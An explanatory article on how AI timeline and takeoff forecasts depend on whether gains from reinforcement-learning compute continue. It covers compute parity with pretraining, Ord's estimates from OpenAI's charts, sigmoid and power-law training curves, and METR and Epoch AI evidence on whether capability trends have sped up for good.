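# How AI timeline and takeoff forecasts depend on continued gains from reinforcement learning

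## Why reinforcement learning compute cannot keep growing at its early pace

AI timeline forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do the work of AI researchers, and takeoff forecasts estimate how fast AI would improve after that. Many recent forecasts of both kinds start from measured trends, and those trends steepened in 2024. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reported that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of "reasoning models" and with AI companies' shift towards reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that had until then used very little computing power. Companies could multiply that small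 amount quickly, but they cannot keep doing so once RL takes up a large part of their training compute. Anyone who extends the fast period forward therefore has to assume something about what comes after it.

### Two stages of training

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts text from a very large body of data, piece by piece, while software adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. The remaining error is the pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) treats pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it.

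RL is the second stage of training, in which the model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* describes the method used by DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model of January 2025. The model writes several answers to each question, so much of the computing goes into generating attempts. According to a primer from Epoch AI, R1 was rewarded only for correct final answers, not for intermediate steps, yet it still learned to write long chains of reasoning that improved its answers. The primer also explains that mathematics and programming came first because software can check a formal proof or run a set of tests for almost nothing. Judging a video edit is slow and expensive by comparison, and a robot arm may need several minutes for a single attempt.

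RL also made inference scaling worthwhile. Inference scaling means using more compute each time someone uses the model, mainly for longer reasoning, to get better answers. Asking the original GPT-4 to think for longer soon stopped helping, but models trained with RL benefit much more from the extra time. However, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

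Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on RL, so comparing models with similar loss gives a rough idea of what RL adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to RL.

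### From the "crossover point" to an estimate

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an early explanation of RL's rapid gains in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Training follows scaling laws, under which results improve smoothly as spending multiplies. In Amodei's made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending, or order of magnitude (OOM), adds 20 percentage points. Better methods reduce the spending needed for any given result. A twofold "compute multiplier", for instance, cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Forecasters combine both effects into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. It measures how much compute older methods would have needed for the same result.

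Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL in early 2025. Raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, he wrote, and companies were racing to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions. He called this a "crossover point", when a powerful new method is still early enough in its development to improve quickly, and expected it to pass as companies moved up the scaling curve. It had to pass soon because, if RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, an RL stage that cost $1 million in January 2025 would cost $1 billion a year later and $1 trillion in January 2027, at constant prices.

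In May 2025, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, tried to estimate how much further RL compute could grow. The estimate started from a chart in OpenAI's o3 announcement that plotted scores on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute. On that chart, o3 had ten times the compute of o1, which was released only four months earlier. The presenters did not specify the type of compute. Josh You argued that it was almost certainly RL compute, because the first version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be hardly possible if that were all the compute used to train it.

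OpenAI had published no absolute figure to go with this ratio, so Epoch AI used an estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1. In an earlier issue of the same newsletter, Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP), at a cost of roughly $1 million. This was about 20% of the compute used to pretrain R1's base model, but less than 1% of the compute used in the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

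Two other models with public training details had smaller RL stages. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used around 1e23 FLOP for RL. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had 90 RL training steps, with 64 problems per step, eight attempts per problem and perhaps 10,000 tokens per attempt. This gives an estimate of about 460 million tokens, or under 1e20 FLOP for a model of that size. Neither model is a good guide to RL compute at the frontier, because both were first trained on worked solutions written by other reasoning models.

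Total training compute at the frontier was growing about 4x a year. RL compute is part of that total, so it cannot outgrow it for long. Epoch AI concluded that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months from near R1's level, it would probably reach the overall frontier by 2026 and then slow to 4x a year.

### The arithmetic of compute parity

Compute parity is the point at which reinforcement learning (RL) uses about as much compute as pretraining. The RL runway is the room left for RL compute to grow faster than total training compute.

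Suppose RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, two orders of magnitude (OOMs) below parity. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it gains 3 OOMs a year. If pretraining compute grows 4x a year, in step with total training compute, it gains about 0.6. The gap then closes at 2.4 OOMs a year, so RL matches pretraining in about ten months (2 ÷ 2.4 = 0.83 years). Over that time, RL compute grows a little more than 300-fold and pretraining compute roughly triples.

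The same sum with other starting points and other paces gives these times to parity:

| RL compute at the start, as a share of pretraining | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 1% | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 0.1% | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |

The starting share is the most uncertain input, but it affects the result least. A tenfold error moves parity by only five months at the middle pace. Every entry in the table falls within two years.

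Once RL compute reaches parity, its growth drops from a thousandfold a year to about fourfold. A tenfold increase like the one from o1 to o3, which took four months, would then take about 20 months.

A company can keep RL compute growing quickly for somewhat longer by giving RL more than half of its training compute. But going from half to all of it is only one doubling, or 0.3 OOMs, and RL needs a pretrained model to start from. In principle, a company could also move chips from experiments into the final training run. Epoch AI found that final training runs are a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. This is also a one-time gain, and it would leave less compute for experiments, many of which may have to run in parallel to find out which problems and reward schemes work.

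### What is now known about the RL share

Patchy public evidence suggests that RL compute at some leading companies reached the same order of magnitude as pretraining compute in 2025 or 2026, roughly when Epoch AI expected. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. A month later, *Grok 4* (2025), a model announcement from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, reported that the company had run RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. The run used over ten times more compute than any before it. xAI also reported a sixfold improvement in compute efficiency, but did not make clear whether the tenfold figure already includes it.

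Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, took the tenfold increase over Grok 3 as further evidence that companies were increasingly improving their models after pretraining. How close xAI came to parity is less certain. The newsletter Interconnects noted that xAI's chart of RL compute had no labels on its vertical axis and warned against treating it as precise. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, and also noted that xAI's public statements are often vague.

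In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), Kourabi and Patel attribute the major recent gains to growth in RL compute and describe the leading companies as intent on increasing it further. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that 85% of its model's compute went to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That figure combines RL with other training, and Cursor did not have to pretrain the base model itself. It shows that RL-heavy training is practical, but it is weak evidence about how companies that do their own pretraining divide their compute.

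Anthropic has instead disclosed a limit on total training compute. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification that this includes RL. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. Still, a frontier that stood at 1e26 FLOP in May 2025 and grew 4x a year would have reached about 9e26 by December 2026, and most of these models fall far short of that. Their RL stages must also have used less than 1e26 FLOP, so the assumed 4x pace after parity may be too high for them.

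The pace of pretraining progress has also changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's loss figures as showing little difference between the pretraining of GPT-4 and that of GPT-5.2, almost three years later. That would mean OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, attributes the change to OpenAI fixing its pretraining after two years of failing to scale it up, then applying the research and chips it had accumulated in the meantime. More pretraining compute would give RL compute more room to grow before it reaches parity with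 pretraining, but a fall in loss from better algorithms alone would not.

None of these disclosures includes the RL share for a leading model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Forecasters can be fairly confident that RL compute is no longer growing tenfold every four months, but much less confident about which month that pace ended.

### Three meanings of "flattening"

People who expect the gains from RL to flatten may have any of three things in mind, and the consequences differ a good deal.

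One possibility is that RL compute grows more slowly while returns stay constant. Each tenfold increase still produces the same improvement, but RL's yearly contribution falls to a fifth of what it was because compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year instead of 3. Overall progress slows by less. Epoch AI estimated that progress on ECI sped up by 90% in 2024, so if the earlier pace is 1, the later pace is 1.9. If all of the extra 0.9 came from RL and the contributions simply add, cutting it to a fifth leaves a pace of 1.18, a little above the old trend and about 60% of the fast one. This is only a rough estimate of the scale, partly because OpenAI's stalled pretraining already makes the baseline of 1 doubtful.

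Better algorithms would make the slowdown less severe. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that RL has probably become substantially more compute-efficient since o1 and o3, though it notes that public data on RL scaling are limited. If RL methods became 4x more efficient every year, both before and after parity, growth in effective RL compute would fall from 3.6 OOMs a year to 1.2, a threefold slowdown instead of a fivefold one. In May 2025, Epoch AI also raised the possibility that data and algorithms, more than compute, had driven most of the progress in reasoning models. If so, progress might stay fast after compute growth slows.

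Flattening can also mean diminishing returns, where each tenfold increase in compute improves performance less than the one before. The early curves for o1 and R1 looked roughly log-linear, with each tenfold increase bringing about the same gain, but they covered only mathematics and coding over a short range of compute. Josh You of Epoch AI knew of no rigorous scaling laws for this kind of training. He thought it could disappoint if developers ran short of suitable hard problems or if skill at checkable tasks carried over poorly to fuzzier work. If the gain from each tenfold increase halved just as compute growth slowed, RL's yearly contribution would fall to a tenth of its earlier level.

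The most severe version is a ceiling, where more RL compute adds nothing and further progress has to come from pretraining, inference scaling or some new method. Epoch AI thought it very likely that o3 was not at such a ceiling, partly because OpenAI's researchers, who could see the next models, were so confident. Diminishing returns can have nearly the same effect. If every tenfold increase gives half the gain of the last, the total gain from all future increases can't exceed twice the gain from the first. At 0.6 OOMs a year, two tenfold increases take more than three years, so a forecaster looking only as far as 2030 might not be able to distinguish the two cases.

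How slower growth in reinforcement learning compute affects a forecast depends on what the forecast predicts. Many forecasters extend the trend in time horizon and estimate when it will reach some milestone. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person four hours. In the forecasts behind AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the milestone is the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that does all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, far faster and more cheaply. The group's later AI Futures Model uses the Automated Coder (AC), which arrives when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is a more demanding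 milestone, requiring AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Two further outputs concern speed. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company, and takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If gains from RL flatten, the coding milestones might be delayed by years while the speed of takeoff barely changes. The flattening might also have little effect because it comes after AI has already automated much of the research. The question is which of these outputs would change, and by how much, if compute growth slowed, if returns diminished, or if RL reached a ceiling.

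## What training curves say about returns after parity

A training curve plots a model's test score against its training compute. For RL, the slope determines how much progress developers lose when RL compute grows fourfold a year instead of a thousandfold. Leading companies have published few such curves, and some of those have no numbers on the horizontal axis. The rest of the evidence comes from controlled experiments, which give exact figures but for much smaller models.

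### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

Ord's argument of October 2025 starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition against RL compute and against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord inferred that both are logarithmic and cover about two orders of magnitude. Over that range, extra inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much compute.

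On OpenAI's o3 chart, the score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows by four orders of magnitude. That is 15.5 points for each tenfold increase, compared with 16.5 on the o1 chart. At those slopes, a 60-point gain takes between 4,300 and 7,400 times as much compute, so the figure of 10,000 is rounded up.

Ord's rule also implies that using ten times more RL compute improves performance about as much as using three times more inference compute. OpenAI's charts fit this for o1 and o3, since o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute and o1 needs roughly three times as many tokens to match it. o3 likewise needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute,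 which Ord infers from the rule itself.

The last step converts RL compute into its pretraining equivalent. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before, and Ord cites estimates that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Matching that increase in inference takes 1,000,000 times more RL compute, so RL would need that much more to produce a jump the size of a GPT generation. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute is therefore worth about a 1,000-fold increase in RL compute.

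This step is the weakest because it multiplies two rough ratios and uses their product as an exponent. If RL needed 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as inference instead of twice as many, the estimate would fall from a million to about 30,000.

### What a tenfold increase costs at parity

The argument about total compute is stronger because it does not depend on the slope. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute from 0.01 to 0.1 units raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 units, or about 9%. At parity, RL also uses 1 unit, so a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 units, a factor of 5.5. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 9.2.

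If total training compute grows 4x a year, a 5.5-fold increase takes about 15 months, provided the company adds nothing to pretraining in the meantime. Based on the slope of the o3 chart, that increase would bring about 15 points. The step from o1 to o3 brought the same gain with perhaps a tenth more total training compute.

Ord estimated that by October 2025 companies had multiplied RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase from parity would multiply the total cost by about 500,000. He thought one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he predicted appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026, partly because a lot of new compute was about to arrive.

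### Objections to the estimate

Ord's slopes come from a few charts by one company, and the RL curves cover only one contest, AIME. Returns could well be lower on work that is harder to grade. Ord similarly argued in the discussion thread that RL improves only skills that have verifiable rewards and that companies care enough about to train, so benchmarks have become less representative of other skills.

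Most of the other objections suggest that he was too pessimistic. He attributed the shallow slope to RL getting less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. One reader objected that a constant handicap shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without making it flatter. The handicap would flatten the curve only if it grew during training.

Longer reasoning could have that effect. DeepSeek also trained a model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, and its answers grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens, roughly in proportion to the amount of training. If each step takes more compute as answers lengthen like this, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. Using 100 times more compute then allows only ten times more steps, which alone would halve the slope. Ord accepted that his information argument did not have quite the right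 shape. The reader guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, not 3 times, so a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. That is still a large increase after parity, but it is at least a hundred times smaller than Ord's figure.

Developers can also limit how long a model reasons. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL training with a penalty on thinking time. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again as its answers lengthened. So RL gains do not always require longer outputs, although this model's later gains did come with them.

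Another critic argued that RL raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. If 10,000 times more RL were equivalent to 100 times more inference, a version of Grok 4 with almost no RL should match the finished model when given 100 times longer to think. The critic doubted that it would, and expected the next three orders of magnitude of RL to bring at least as much improvement as the last three. Ord replied that he also saw most of the benefit in unlocking longer reasoning, and that users must then pay for that reasoning every time. He also conceded that the essay's line about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence was stronger than he had intended. Their remaining disagreement was largely about whether longer tasks will be valuable enough for customers to pay for the extra tokens.

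That cost can fall over time. A company can let a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check and train the next model on them, so that it reaches similar answers with less thinking. The inference compute then also produces training data, a benefit that Ord's comparison leaves out. Epoch AI likewise replied that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. These savings apply to tasks that models can already do at great expense, but they are weaker evidence about how much the next level of capability will cost.

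Finally, a slope read off a chart assumes that training methods stay as they were. Controlled experiments show how much those methods matter.

### Saturating curves

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of running RL. (A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.) Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each of them 16 times at regular intervals. They then fitted the pass rate R to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

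R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first half predicted that the pass rate would level off at 0.645, and it did level off near 0.65. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, also looked like a reasonable fit to the first half, but it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem.

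A log-linear fit is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so it has no ceiling. On a sigmoid, the gains are concentrated in the middle, and with the longest run's value of B, 1.7, they end abruptly. The tenfold increase in compute leading up to C_mid brings 48% of the total gain, the next tenfold increase brings another 48%, and the one after that brings about 2%. A developer who had seen only the middle of the curve would therefore have little warning that the gains were about to end.

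However, the equation applies to a fixed model and set of problems, and the ceiling, A, changes when the developer changes the setup. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fitted curve, extra compute alone could not have produced that gain under the old method. Allowing longer answers and using larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a far higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute.

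Some of these effects overlap. When Khatri and colleagues removed single components from their final recipe, most versions still reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) similarly separates data, checker quality, context and architecture, which can change the ceiling, from choices such as the loss function and sampling, which mostly change how fast training approaches it.

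### What the 2026 experiments add

It is hard to tell in advance whether a training curve will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and a sigmoid to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, and the two fits were often almost identical. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The other run, which started from the same model but also trained on 5,000 coding problems, levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

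A tenfold increase in compute past parity is one order of magnitude (OOM), more than three times as far on a log scale as a doubling, which is 0.3 OOMs. OpenAI's o1 chart covers the range from 33% to 66%, where an S-curve looks most like a straight line. Ord presumed that the chart's points were the central part of a larger S-curve, so his slope may be about right for that range but too steep beyond it.

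Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a pattern between these two. They trained 63 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, and each tenfold increase in compute cut the failure rate by about the same proportion. With a hypothetical cut of one fifth, a model that fails half its problems would fail 40% after one tenfold increase, 32% after a second and 26% after a third. The gains would shrink from 10 points to 8 to 6, but never stop. But this formula has a built-in ceiling of 100%, which the power-law fit wrongly predicted for Khatri's longest run.

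Larger models learned more efficiently in Tan's experiments, but the advantage began to fade above 32 billion parameters. Training on mathematics improved coding and science only marginally, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. But repeating the same problems up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, so a shortage of problems is less of a constraint than it might seem.

More pretraining can also make RL more productive. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. Chess required little enough compute that they could vary both stages, in 36 combinations. Scores rose log-linearly with RL compute, and the slope was steeper for models that had seen more pretraining data. A smaller test with a 1-billion-parameter language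 model on mathematics showed the same pattern. If this holds for frontier models, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL need not shrink, as long as pretraining data also keeps growing.

The chess results also allow a rough check on Ord's exchange rate, in which one OOM of pretraining is worth 3 of RL. Shen and colleagues estimated that the best share of compute for RL rises from about 20% to 28% as budgets grow. At the best split, an extra FLOP brings the same gain in either stage, so the ratio of pretraining to RL compute equals the ratio of their gains per OOM. A 20% share therefore implies that one OOM of pretraining is worth 4 of RL, and a 28% share implies 2.6, which puts Ord's figure within the range.

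Such different evidence agrees surprisingly well, and some of the agreement may be luck. The chess budgets were at least 100,000 times smaller than those of frontier models, and the ratio was falling as they grew. RL also teaches language models skills that they can't learn from existing text, such as carrying out long tasks with software tools, so a company may sensibly spend far more than 28% on it.

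The log-linear results also call for caution. Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line because most of their runs ended before gains levelled off, and slopes did flatten on easy puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered. Meta reported log-linear gains for Muse Spark on its training problems and smooth improvement on unseen tasks. This is valuable recent evidence from a large developer, but Meta measured RL in training steps and did not say how much compute they took. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best results in the game environment Craftax did not follow one log-linear law throughout training, and argues against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments.

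### The range of returns a forecaster could use

The three meanings of flattening correspond to three shapes of curve, and each has some experimental support:

| Kind of flattening | Shape of curve | Gain from the next tenfold increase in RL compute | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower compute growth, constant returns | Log-linear | Same as the last one, about 16 points on AIME | OpenAI's o1 and o3 charts; Meta; Shen and colleagues |
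| Diminishing returns | Power law in the failure rate | Same proportion of the remaining failures, so fewer points each time | Tan and colleagues |
| Ceiling | Sigmoid | 48% of the total gain if compute is at the midpoint, about 2% if it is ten times higher | Khatri and colleagues; one of the two runs by Cheng and colleagues |

If RL compute grows 4x a year after parity, the log-linear curve implies that RL would add about 10 AIME points a year, compared with 48 at the earlier pace of tenfold growth every four months. Ord's 10,000-fold increase, which took 16 months at that earlier pace, would take six to seven years. If RL methods also became 4x more efficient each year, an equivalent increase would take a little over three years.

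On the sigmoid, the result depends on where the model is on the curve when growth slows. A model at the midpoint would make 41% of its total gain in the first year, 8% in the second and about 1% in the third. A model ten times past the midpoint would have little left to gain from the same problems.

Of the three shapes, the ceiling is the best documented but the hardest to apply to a forecast, because it describes one model training on one set of problems, and leading developers replace both with every generation. A series of S-curves on new and harder tasks can add up to a nearly straight line as long as suitable tasks last. Constant or moderately diminishing returns therefore look like a better central assumption than a general ceiling. However, none of these curves covers a frontier model past parity, so a forecast should also include a case in which new tasks run short and the gains from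 RL nearly stop.

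## Whether capability trends show a one-time jump or a lasting faster pace

Most forecasters extend trends across many models rather than one model's training curve, and those trends have been steeper since 2024. If a rapid increase in RL compute caused the change, progress should slow towards its earlier pace once that increase ends, although models would keep their existing gains. If the cause is more lasting, the recent pace is a better guide to future progress. The main measures showed no slowdown by late 2026, but by then other inputs to AI progress had also changed and the measures had become less reliable.

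### The measured acceleration

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimated it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and having AI models attempt the same ones. It initially found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, a little over four months.

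The choice of tasks affects that figure. METR's earlier task set gave 165 days for the period since 2023, with a confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, at about 196 days.

Epoch AI's index shows a larger change. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. That average of 6 combines two very different years, as the scores of some record-setting models show:

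| Period | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 |
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4.5 | 11 |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | o1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 13 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 15 |

The first two rows contain only non-reasoning models, which barely improved for a year after GPT-4, then gained 11 points in the next year, not far below the pace of reasoning models. Each row compares just two models, whose scores are uncertain by several points, and GPT-4 may have been unusually advanced for its time. Still, Epoch AI dates the acceleration in ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and Amodei described RL spending as small even in early 2025, so RL probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration. METR's data, in which Epoch AI finds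 a 40% acceleration in October 2024, fit the RL explanation better.

### Epoch AI's tests for a break

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible trend curves on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

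A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so the researchers tested each candidate curve on data that had not been used to fit it. They fitted the curve to the scores of early models, predicted the scores of later ones, then added one more observation and repeated this. They judged each curve mainly by its average error over the following six months. They also removed observations to check whether the ranking of the curves depended on a few models.

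On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The initial jump is easy to see in the ECI scores, where OpenAI's o1 scored 7.5 points more in December 2024 than the best non-reasoning model of the time. That is over a year of progress at 6 points a year. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test can't give a precise growth rate.

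These results are evidence against a pure jump, in which the reasoning line would be higher but no steeper. They provide much less evidence about a gradual catch-up, because none of the eight curves can speed up and later slow down again, and a catch-up looks just like a steeper line while it lasts.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that Epoch AI says recent RL training has not focused on. If RL caused the acceleration elsewhere, one would expect this pattern for skills that companies did not train directly. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

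### The catch-up reading

A level shift moves a trend forward by a fixed amount of time without changing its slope. If the slope increases instead, the lead over the old trend keeps growing.

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months at the fast pace of one doubling every four months, and 24 months at the old pace of one every seven, so a return to the old pace would delay this milestone by ten months. The delay is longer for more distant milestones. Reaching 2,000 hours, a working year, would take seven doublings, or 28 months at the fast pace and 49 at the old one.

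In 2025, Vladimir Nesov argued that METR's trend had probably steepened because RL compute was quickly catching up with pretraining compute. He wrote that if the catch-up ended soon, it would move the older trend forward by less than a year in total.

Whether that limit has held depends on the size of the acceleration. Each month at the four-month pace equals 1.75 months at the seven-month pace, so a lead that began growing in October 2024 reached a year after 16 months, in February 2026. With Epoch AI's estimate of a 40% acceleration, the lead would reach a year after 30 months, in April 2027. The shift appears much larger on ECI. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about 17 points above a line rising 6 points a year from GPT-4, a lead of nearly three years at that pace.

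Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made a similar argument in the project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). He considered whether the steeper METR trend was an early sign of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. There are theoretical reasons to expect this for time horizons, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. He leaned against this explanation because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, which the theory does not predict. The increase in RL since 2024 would explain both speedups.

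Since that increase could not last, Kokotajlo expected growth to return towards its long-run average "starting about now", or once RL used most of the training compute. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. But he considered it plausible, though unlikely, that horizons were beginning their final climb towards infinity.

### Reasons the faster pace might last

The theoretical case for superexponential growth is that long tasks draw on general skills, such as planning and correcting one's own mistakes. An AI with enough of these skills to do several weeks of work might need little more to do several months of it. RL on long tasks could teach such skills, and the gains could then continue after growth in RL compute slowed. One reader of a review by the writer Benjamin Todd objected that people do not develop this way, because a junior programmer who handles multi-week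 tasks well is not automatically as good as a senior one at guiding a large project for years.

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that steady trends in AI are the sum of many advances, some of which seem enormous to the people working on them. Without those advances, progress would have slowed. A promising new method is therefore usually a reason to expect the trend to continue, and only rarely a reason to expect faster progress.

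Greenblatt counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that broke the trend on a massive scale: deep learning at substantial scale, starting with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and possibly the scaling-up of generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1. He thinks RL and reasoning models probably made progress somewhat faster than the trend in 2025, but didn't cause a break of that size. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he had estimated that METR's horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, which made progress about 50% faster than the historical rate. He had earlier seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, perhaps with an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but the large increases in RL had not produced any very large jumps.

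The "one more scale-up" in Greenblatt's title refers to a hope that better RL environments, the tasks and automatic checks that models train on, would suddenly speed up progress. People who held this view thought companies had increased RL compute but wasted much of it on poor tasks. Greenblatt replied that companies had been buying better environments all along, so the trend already included that improvement. He expected environments to keep improving gradually. A company that spent $1 billion on environments could buy a million of them at $1,000 each, and methods for building them would also improve.

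His argument also complicates Nesov's calculation. Subtracting the effect of RL leaves the old trend only if that trend would have continued without RL. It might not have, since frontier ECI scores barely rose in the year after GPT-4. RL may then have replaced older sources of progress that were running out, as well as adding new gains. If so, the pace after parity depends largely on whether another advance replaces RL, and progress would not necessarily settle at either the old rate or the new one.

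### What 2026 showed

There was no sign that year of the slowdown Kokotajlo expected. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record ECI score rose by 7.4 points, a pace of 15 points a year. The rough calculation for slower RL growth with constant returns gave a pace about 60% of the recent one, which would have meant a rise of only about 4.3 points over those six months.

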